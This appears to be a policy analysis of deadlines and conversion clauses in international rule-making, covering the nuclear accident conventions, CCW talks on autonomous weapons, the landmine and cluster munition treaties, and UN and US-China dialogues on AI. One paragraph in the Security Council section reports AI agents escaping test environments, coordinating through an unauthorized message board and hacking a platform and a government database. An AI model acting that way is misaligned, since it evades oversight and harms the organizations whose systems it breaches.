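Governments can change what they want within days of an accident. In September 1982, the IAEA's board approved an expert group's recommendations on how countries should help one another after a nuclear accident. Voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance followed in January 1984. A year later, the agency published a second set, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), on what a government should tell its neighbors if radioactive material might cross a border.

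On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries, and it admitted the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout that morning. The guidelines covered this situation, but the Soviet government had ignored them.

In early May 1986, the leaders of the seven largest Western economies called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. Later that month, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system. The IAEA's board then set up a group of government experts, who met for four weeks in July and August and started from the existing guidelines. On 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted and began signing two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. The notification convention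 entered into force a month later, because it needed only three states to accept it. The assistance convention followed in February 1987.

The guidelines explain part of this speed, because experts had already worked out what information neighbors would need and how a country should ask for help. The new duties also require very little of a government unless an accident occurs. And the Soviet Union, the state with the most reason to resist, wanted to repair its reputation.

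The notification convention requires a government to report a release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. It sets no numerical threshold and leaves the first judgment to the country that has the accident. A large release is harder to hide, because other countries can detect the fallout, as Sweden did.

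After Chernobyl, governments took until 1994 to adopt a treaty on the harder question of how safe reactors should be. That treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, imposes general duties and mutual reviews but no detailed standards. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Switzerland proposed strengthening the convention so that operators would have to improve existing reactors as well as new ones. Other governments feared the cost. In February 2015, the parties concluded that they could not reach consensus and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

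Fukushima was a comparably serious accident, and governments already had a treaty they could amend. An accident therefore seems to open treaty talks quickly when governments have a nearly finished text and the duties cost little to carry out. When the remedy is expensive, governments may adopt only another voluntary instrument, even after four years of attention. It would also be hard to design a clause around such events, since nobody had agreed in 1985 that a disaster would turn the guidelines into a treaty.

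### What makes a benchmark usable

The table compares who judged each result with who could act on it.

| Case | Test | Who judged | Who could make rules binding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers | 140 grams by 2008 | European Commission | EU legislators, by majority | Law 26 months after the Commission's finding |
| Sea dumping | Safety of dumping | Expert panels, then governments | Parties to the London Convention, by two-thirds vote | Ban in 1993, without a clear scientific finding |
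| CORSIA | Share of 2018 air traffic | ICAO, from its statistics | ICAO's members, who can notify differences | Mandatory phase due in 2027 |
| Autonomous ships | None; the trial informs the text | IMO's safety committee | Parties to SOLAS, by two-thirds vote and silence | Mandatory code planned for 2032 |
| Nuclear accidents | None agreed beforehand | Governments | Each state, by joining a new treaty | Two conventions in five months |

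The measure works best if officials already collect the data for another purpose and can check it independently. Car registrations and air traffic met both conditions. The safety of dumping did not, because judging it meant estimating small risks over long periods and deciding how much risk people should accept. More research could improve the estimates but could not settle how much risk was acceptable. A body that wants a scientific trigger therefore needs to agree beforehand what level of risk is too high and which side prevails if the evidence is unclear.

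Even good data arrive late. The Commission based its 2007 finding largely on 2004 figures, and the final result for 2008 appeared only in 2010. If a body waits for the last figure before drafting, the voluntary phase will last several years longer than planned. An interim benchmark can save time, but only if members that meet it are on course for the final target.

A body that assesses whether a target has been met is rarely impartial if it also has the authority to act on the result. The Commission could act on its own finding by proposing a law, but it also had to keep working with the governments and companies it was judging, which gave it a reason to wait. The expert panels on dumping were more independent but had much less power. They could not rule on whether the test had been met, so governments accepted the parts of their reports that suited them. ICAO's statisticians avoid both problems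 because members settled the consequences when they chose the formula.

Drafting a text in advance shortens the last step. The IAEA's experts needed only four weeks because they already had the guidelines. The Commission, by contrast, had no draft law ready when it announced in February 2007 that it intended to legislate. But states that oppose binding rules may also oppose writing a draft, since they know it will be available when public opinion turns against them.

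The bodies with a planned route to binding rules also had existing treaties to build on, which most voluntary frameworks lack. EU members had accepted in their founding treaties that a majority could legislate, and parties to the London Convention and SOLAS had accepted simplified ways of changing the rules. ICAO could add its scheme to the standards under a convention that almost every country had joined. Only the nuclear guidelines had to become entirely new treaties, and it took a disaster to bring that about. A voluntary code with no existing treaty behind it could copy the 140-gram target or the 2018 traffic threshold and still have no quick route to binding rules.

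## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons under a consensus rule

Even when a treaty already exists, adding binding rules to it can be slow. Autonomous weapons, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention whose parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. They have adopted five protocols, the latest in 2003. But they decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a new protocol, or even talks on one.

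The consensus rule has not always prevented agreement. In October 1995, the parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The US government had dropped its opposition only weeks earlier. The American and Russian governments still oppose a ban on autonomous weapons.

### From informal meetings to a three-year mandate

The parties first took up the subject in 2013. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts to "discuss the questions" the technology raised. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is open to any party. Its first planned session, in August 2017, did not take place because some governments had not paid their dues.

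In 2019, the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had developed. They agreed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are voluntary and mostly restate duties that governments already had. The parties set no date or test for turning them into a protocol.

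Later mandates moved the group closer to drafting rules without promising a treaty. In 2022, its task was the "elaboration, by consensus, of possible measures". *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), from Argentina and nine other delegations, proposed a route to a binding text, but the parties did not take it up. In 2023, they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". Under this wording, supporters of a treaty could describe the work as preparation for a protocol and opponents could describe it as preparation for guidelines.

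According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, this was the group's first three-year mandate. The parties asked the group to report to their Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, but wanted the work finished "preferably before the end of 2025". The group missed the earlier date and used the full three years.

The best-known deadline came from outside the convention. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), urged governments to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. They repeated the call in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*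 (2026). Neither had the power to impose the date, and nothing would change if governments ignored it.

The call may have encouraged governments that already wanted a treaty, but it put no pressure on the states that had to change their minds. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to "move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

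### What the experts agreed and what they left out

The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft in 2024 and revised it over two and a half years. The group met formally for 30 days in total and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Burkhalter notes in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that governments had agreed on a definition of the weapons and some basic principles.

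The chair summarized the text at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text covers human judgment and control, ways to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use. It also requires that people be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. In den Bosch called the text "a monumental result".

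At the same meeting, the Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. So the deadline produced a common text partly by giving objectors their greatest influence at the end. Austria still considered the text a solid basis for a protocol and warned that another mandate limited to deliberation would not settle the remaining disputes.

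The Russian delegate welcomed the report but wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions, because humanitarian law already applied in full. The delegate also argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

The United States objected on somewhat different grounds. In a 2025 exchange described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation considered a term in the draft too far from existing law and wanted a single understanding of the legal requirements, not "a subjective approach that varies in its implementation depending on the state". Austria replied that the term was close to existing concepts and that a new technology needed some new ones.

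Russia and the United States both preferred existing law, but their arguments are hard to reconcile. Russia wanted each state to decide the form of human control, which would allow the variation that the United States warned about. A protocol with an agreed definition of control could meet the American concern if the US government agreed to be bound by it. By 2026, however, the United States favored voluntary guidelines.

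### How many governments wanted a treaty

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, in which all UN members can vote, called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In 2023, the United States had voted for a milder resolution that mainly asked for a UN report on autonomous weapons.

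The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because a government could vote for "an instrument" and still want a voluntary one. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the campaign Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the November conference, gives a better measure. Its count may be slightly high, since Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Reuters put the number in favor at around 100, in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

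If all 128 parties had voted under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would have been enough to open treaty talks, and supporters would probably have had them. Under the consensus rule, the number of supporters mattered only if they could embarrass the remaining governments into not objecting.

### Five days in Geneva

In early October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the first proposal for a new mandate, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. His proposal added five days of negotiations but moved the due date for the draft protocol to 2028. Stop Killer Robots wanted a strict one-year limit and argued that states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol.

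The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday, 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia objected to the agenda and that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day. Delegates got around the Russian veto by continuing informally, without observers such as the European Union. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* had noted that states had blocked observers and disputed the rules at earlier CCW meetings, and that it seemed hard to find a delegation willing to chair the conference.

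The US delegation then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by NPR and Politico. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol.

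A clear majority initially backed Schialer's proposal, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets. Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, follows the changes through the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The table compares the proposals and the result with the previous mandate.

| Version | Task | Intended result | Timetable |
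|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate of 2023 | "Consider and formulate", by consensus | Elements of an instrument, legal nature open | 30 days over 2024 to 2026 |
| Seven states, early October 2026 | Negotiate | Draft protocol | 25 days, finishing in 2027 |
| Schialer, 23 October | Negotiate | Draft protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 |
| Draft of Friday afternoon | Negotiate | "Framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law | |
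| Draft of Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | |
| Adopted on 21 November | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument", legal force open | Experts report in 2028 |

The supporters had given up the word "protocol" by 2 a.m. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Both terms were gone by 3:30, and negotiators announced the deal an hour later.

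The change of verb probably matters less than the change of noun. "Elaborate" is common in treaty mandates. In 2017, for example, the UN General Assembly asked governments to "elaborate the text" of a legally binding instrument on the high seas. The CCW decision does not specify a legally binding instrument, so governments can work for two years on a draft protocol, a set of guidelines or a mixture, and then disagree about which one they have written.

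The accounts do not show how much of the result was due to Russia alone. Because Russia refused the decisive wording, the US government did not have to reveal whether it would have blocked it too. Under a consensus rule, one state's open objection can let several others keep quiet about theirs. Persuading Russia in 2028 might therefore only reveal another state's objection.

The deadline pushed governments to settle that night, but the concessions came mostly from those that wanted a treaty. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that these governments feared leaving with nothing. The expert group's mandate was ending, and Russia could block a new one. This fits the earlier prediction that a state content to let talks end can demand a narrower mandate in return for letting them continue.

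### Two judgments of the result

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. They argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Switzerland had supported opening negotiations in 2025 and considered the CCW the most suitable forum for them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

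The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not given a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. Before the meeting, it had asked for binding rules within a year. Løvold argued that Russia and the United States had kept a veto over any later move toward binding rules within the convention, and that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue one outside it.

The Swiss are right that the new mandate goes further than the last one, because the experts will now write an instrument and not only elements for one. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". But a protocol would require another decision by consensus. The parties also did not say what would happen if the experts had no agreed text by 2028, so a government that prefers to keep talking loses nothing by letting the date pass.

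The mandate could also delay action elsewhere. A government that is unsure about a separate treaty can now reasonably say it wants to wait for the experts. That would have been harder to say if the conference had ended without a decision. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had reminded governments that they would have other procedural options if they could not agree on a protocol mandate by consensus.

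### Landmines: fourteen months to a ban

Governments have twice before left the CCW to write a treaty elsewhere. In May 1996, its parties tightened their protocol on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. That October, Canada hosted about fifty sympathetic governments in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy surprised most of them by inviting them back to sign a ban by December 1997.

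Austria prepared a draft, and supporters discussed it at a series of meetings in Europe. Governments had to endorse a declaration supporting a ban before they could take full part in the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997. The conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The US government joined late and asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a longer transition, among other changes. The other governments refused, and it withdrew its proposals. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation.

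The Ottawa Convention entered into force in March 1999. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost ended. The Landmine Monitor, a civil society project, recorded around 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. Clearance and the end of several wars also contributed to the decline.

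The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines. The US military still used almost none for many years, which suggests that the ban had some influence on a government it did not bind. It did not restrain Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The US government sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and recorded casualties worldwide exceeded 6,000 that year.

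The war also led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, to withdraw from the convention between December 2025 and February 2026. They no longer thought they could defend themselves without mines. A treaty that the major military powers have not joined is most likely to lose the members that fear those powers.

### Cluster munitions: a last-minute change of position

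Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. In November 2006, states at the CCW's Third Review Conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them, and Norway immediately invited interested governments to separate talks. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo pledged to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

The final negotiations took place in Dublin in May 2008. Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions, but two days before the end Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that it would give them up. The timing is good evidence that the approaching date affected one important government, though British campaigners and former generals had also been pressing for the change. The negotiators also made concessions, allowing members to join military operations with states outside the treaty. In Dublin, 107 states adopted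 the text, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions entered into force in August 2010. By the end of 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained about 179 million small bombs. Russia and Ukraine, which are not members, have used cluster munitions since 2022, and the US government began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025.

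The CCW's parties later tried to write their own protocol on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China supported a draft that would have banned only the older types. About fifty states rejected it in November 2011, many of them because it would have made the remaining types look acceptable. The consensus rule can therefore protect supporters of strong rules as well as opponents, if those supporters are prepared to end the talks without an agreement.

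Canada and Norway met their dates largely because of who took part. Governments that had already endorsed the aim set the timetable, and no opponent could extend it or demand a weaker mandate in exchange for letting the talks continue. This also limits what the two cases can prove about deadlines, because most participants were willing to sign something. The date helped determine when they signed and how many exceptions they allowed.

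### Whether autonomous weapons could follow

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons are in some respects in a stronger position than Canada was in October 1996. They have the support of nearly a hundred governments, compared with about fifty for Canada, and three years of work on a common text. They could return to a version from before the deletions of September 2026, since they would no longer need Russian or American consent.

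The General Assembly offers another route. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a conference working by consensus, and within a week the Assembly adopted the text by a large majority. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons at a conference that the Assembly had convened and that could make decisions by vote. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. An Assembly process would include states outside the CCW, but the 163 states that voted in October 2026 for talks inside the CCW might not all support one. In September 2026, Britain described the CCW as "uniquely suited" to the work, and Russia called discussion in other forums "counterproductive".

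A larger problem is that a separate treaty might begin with many members but few of the states most likely to build the weapons. Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which have modern armies and sizable arms industries, joined both earlier treaties. In November 2026, however, Britain and Japan reportedly resisted binding rules, while France and Germany would not insist on a fully binding text.

Governments also have more to give up with autonomous weapons than they did with anti-personnel mines, which many commanders considered dispensable by the 1990s. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Armies facing heavy electronic jamming want drones that can find a target after losing contact with their operators, and a government that expects to fight one of these armies will be reluctant to renounce such drones before its opponent does.

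Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance. A member of the Ottawa Convention can count its mines and destroy them in front of witnesses, but autonomy depends largely on software, and an update could allow a drone that needed an operator's approval for each strike to attack by itself. Members could exchange information on testing and keep records of how a weapon selected its targets, but few armies would show such records to outsiders.

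A narrow rule would reduce these difficulties. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict the others. A treaty limited to weapons that target people would not restrict air defenses against missiles, and it would give campaigners a simple standard for judging any government, whether or not it had joined. Secret violations would still be possible, but regular use in a war would be hard to hide, even if investigators struggled to prove that no person had chosen a particular target.

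Supporters could also prepare a separate process now and announce that it will begin if the CCW has not agreed to negotiate a protocol by the end of 2028. The new date would then have a default outcome, which it now lacks. The announcement would put little pressure on Russia, which could ignore the resulting treaty. It would put more on governments such as Britain, France and Germany, which would have to choose between joining their usual partners and staying outside with the governments that had blocked the talks.

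## The UN AI dialogue and other civilian AI talks

Governments have committed to less on civilian AI than on autonomous weapons, where experts have a text to write and a set year in which to report. Their main forum for civilian AI, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in July 2026 and has no mandate to negotiate rules. Its founding resolution mentions a review due by September 2028. That review is the closest thing to a conversion clause in the UN's work on civilian AI.

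### What resolution 79/325 provides

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, sets out the details and covers only non-military AI.

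Under the resolution, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups attend. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The resolution does not require governments to approve the summary, so the co-chairs can record a demand for binding rules without committing anyone to them.

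Paragraph 8 calls for the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result is to feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Under paragraph 12, the continuation of the panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" during that review.

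As a conversion clause, this provision has a date but no test, such as a finding by the scientific panel, that would move governments to the next step. The resolution does not mention a treaty or ask governments to decide whether they want one. The Assembly would make any decision and can do so by vote, so no single state has the veto that Russia used in Geneva.

The Dialogue probably continues if the Assembly does not act, because paragraph 5 has it meeting annually and gives no final year, and the word "may" allows the Assembly to skip the question. But "continuation" could also mean that both bodies end unless the Assembly renews them, which would make paragraph 12 a sunset clause. The panel's position is slightly different because its 40 members serve three-year terms. The Assembly appointed the first group in February 2026 and will have to choose again by early 2029.

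A lack of funding could end the Dialogue before paragraph 12 does. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. Such contributions can dry up, as they have for the UN's forest forum.

Resolution 79/325 is weaker than the 2012 pledge on the high seas and even the forest resolution of 2000, because both of those put the question of a treaty on the agenda. A government that wants no AI treaty could comply fully with resolution 79/325 without ever having to explain its opposition.

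### How a planned resolution became "common understandings"

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the text, which went through several drafts between March and August 2025. The table shows the two forward-looking provisions from June onward.

| Version | What governments were to produce | Who would lead the work | Future of the panel and the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact | Not specified | "Shall be reviewed" |
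| Third revision, 24 June | An Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the review | Two co-facilitators chosen by the Assembly's president | "May be considered and decided" |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | A declaration, as input to the review | The co-facilitators of the review | "May be considered and decided" |
| Final text, 26 August | "Common understandings", as input to the review | The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue | "May be considered and decided upon" |

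The clause became more ambitious between the second and third revisions, both of which the UN posted on its website. The second would have given AI only a chapter in a wider review. The third, the most ambitious version, requested consultations on a separate resolution on AI governance "to be adopted prior to" the review. No other version in the table required governments to adopt anything by a date.

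Three weeks later, a declaration had replaced the resolution. The UN's fourth revision called for "intergovernmental negotiations", a stronger term than "consultations", and would have let companies and other groups endorse the result. But it no longer required governments to adopt the result before the review. The final text calls for "consultations" again and does not specify any document.

None of these versions promised a treaty, and a General Assembly resolution would not have bound governments either. The third revision mattered because the UN puts its negotiating mandates in Assembly resolutions. The Assembly used resolutions both to decide to develop a high seas treaty and to start formal talks on it. With a resolution on AI governance already scheduled for 2027, supporters of a treaty could have proposed adding a mandate, and opponents would have had to argue against it openly. Any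 member state can still submit its own draft to the Assembly at any time, but supporters lost an agreed occasion to seek a mandate, with two neutral ambassadors already assigned to find a compromise.

The published record does not show who insisted on the change. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an account from a civil society project on digital policy, calls the planned resolution "a contentious point" but does not identify the objectors. The United States is an obvious candidate, because a month after the Assembly adopted the final text, an American official told the Security Council that his government rejected global governance of AI. That is weak evidence about who objected in June, and other governments may have welcomed the provision's removal.

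Governments did accept firm requirements on other matters. The second revision only encouraged candidates for the scientific panel to disclose conflicts of interest, but the third required it, and the final text kept the requirement. Governments also restricted what the panel can publish. It may issue one summary report a year, along with shorter briefs, and the report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore report that a danger has become serious, but it cannot recommend that governments start negotiating in response.

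### The first Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The scientific panel presented a preliminary report on the first day.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including over 60 ministers. The recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary were unequal access to AI, human rights, child protection, and international cooperation. Many speakers called for investment in computing power, data and skills, so that developing countries could build and govern AI as well as use it.

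The Dialogue had no text to adopt, so it is hard to judge whether it succeeded. Its clearest achievement was attendance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Each has a vote in the General Assembly, where a majority could open treaty talks.

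But many of these governments care most about getting access to AI, which a treaty on the dangers of the most advanced models would not give them. An AI negotiation could therefore stall, as the forest talks did, over whether funds or commitments should come first, although both sides would also have something to trade.

On 16 October 2026, the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs for 2027. The next Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May in New York, about four months before the 82nd session opens. The resolution sets no closing date for the consultations on common understandings, but it requires the result to be ready in time to inform the review.

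### The Security Council and the American position

On 23 September 2026, two months after the first Dialogue, France used its turn as president of the Security Council to convene ministers on the risks of the most advanced AI models. The Council is the one UN body that can adopt decisions binding on all members. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the meeting as the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

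Governments had new reasons for concern. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. That month, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier.

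None of this moved the US government toward international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation says China takes the opposite position. The Chinese government has wanted new international institutions for some time, and in July 2025 its premier proposed a world organization for AI cooperation.

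Kratsios was objecting to the kind of progression that a conversion clause is meant to produce. His government had already opposed a much smaller step, the appointment of the scientific panel's members. The General Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

That vote also shows that an American objection can do little to stop the Assembly. A majority could adopt a mandate for an AI treaty in the same way, but the treaty would not bind the United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based. Such opposition has often defeated earlier deadlines, so the review of the Compact is unlikely to lead to a treaty that covers the main developers unless American policy changes first.

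China's support for international institutions is also hard to assess while the United States opposes them. A government risks little by endorsing strong rules if it expects another government to block them. Only China's response to a draft with inspections or limits that applied to Chinese companies would show how much its government would accept.

### Washington and Beijing: an exchange due in November

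The US government was more willing to deal with China directly. Two days after the Security Council met, President Trump and President Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington at which they agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They set a date for a meeting but did not call either measure a step toward a treaty.

The two governments gave different timing for the next exchange. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced that it would occur "by November 2026", and China's State Council "in November 2026". The governments also used different names, because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

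They spoke of a "next" exchange because their officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before the summit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but no second round followed under that arrangement. Setting a date for the next meeting was therefore a modest improvement.

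By 10 November the US-China talks had produced little. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that "we don't have anything to announce", according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail, describing a dialogue in Shenzhen, where the two presidents were about to meet again. The two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

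A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favored "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent's main claim afterward was that the two leaders had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,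 which he counted among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these accounts of the summit mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The presidents discussed AI in November, and neither government had defined an "exchange", so both could reasonably say they had kept their promise. A deadline this loose is easy to meet, and outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about whether the talks are making progress.

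The incident channel has more potential than the dialogue. If officials use it, it could give treaty negotiators a head start like the one the 1985 guidelines on nuclear accidents gave after Chernobyl, particularly in deciding which incidents are serious enough to report.

But an AI incident can be easier to hide than nuclear fallout. A foreign government may have no way to notice an AI system that escapes its developer's control but stays inside the company's network. The channel therefore relies more on each side's honesty, and on each government learning what has happened inside its own companies.

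Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. These summits may put more pressure on officials than the November date did, because each president wants something to announce. But they also favor announcements that the two sides can prepare in a few weeks, which is too little time for a treaty.

### Two dates from people who could not impose them

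Campaigners had asked for much more. On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. Their examples included possible bans on giving AI control over nuclear weapons and on letting it copy itself without human approval.

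The campaigners chose the date because they expected AI to advance quickly. No government had adopted it as a deadline, and missing it would have no consequences. With less than four weeks left, governments are far from such an agreement. The closest they have come is probably the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions, which covers two countries and has no published means of enforcement.

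The deadline may still have helped the campaign. It gave journalists a reason to cover the appeal and lets supporters point to a specific failure, which a request for rules "soon" would not have done. This helps persuade the public over several years, but it gives a reluctant government no reason to agree by the deadline.

Guterres proposed the next deadline on 23 November 2026, at the end of a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He called on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop it within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline. According to allAfrica, the framework would include common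 approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that lack the means to carry it out.

The accounts of Guterres's appeal do not specify whether the framework would be a treaty or a set of guidelines, or which body would draft it. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the date.

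His record with such dates is not encouraging. Two days before he spoke in Bridgetown, governments in Geneva agreed on a timetable that runs well past the end of 2026, his target date for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The new date's one advantage is that it fits the UN's calendar. A framework due in November 2027 would arrive about two months after the 82nd session opens, in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact. The 2027 co-chairs already have to seek common understandings before then, and they could start from Guterres's list. That would give his appeal a forum and an occasion, which the campaign for red lines never had. But the co-chairs need governments to agree, and the American objection to global governance applies to a framework as much as to a treaty.

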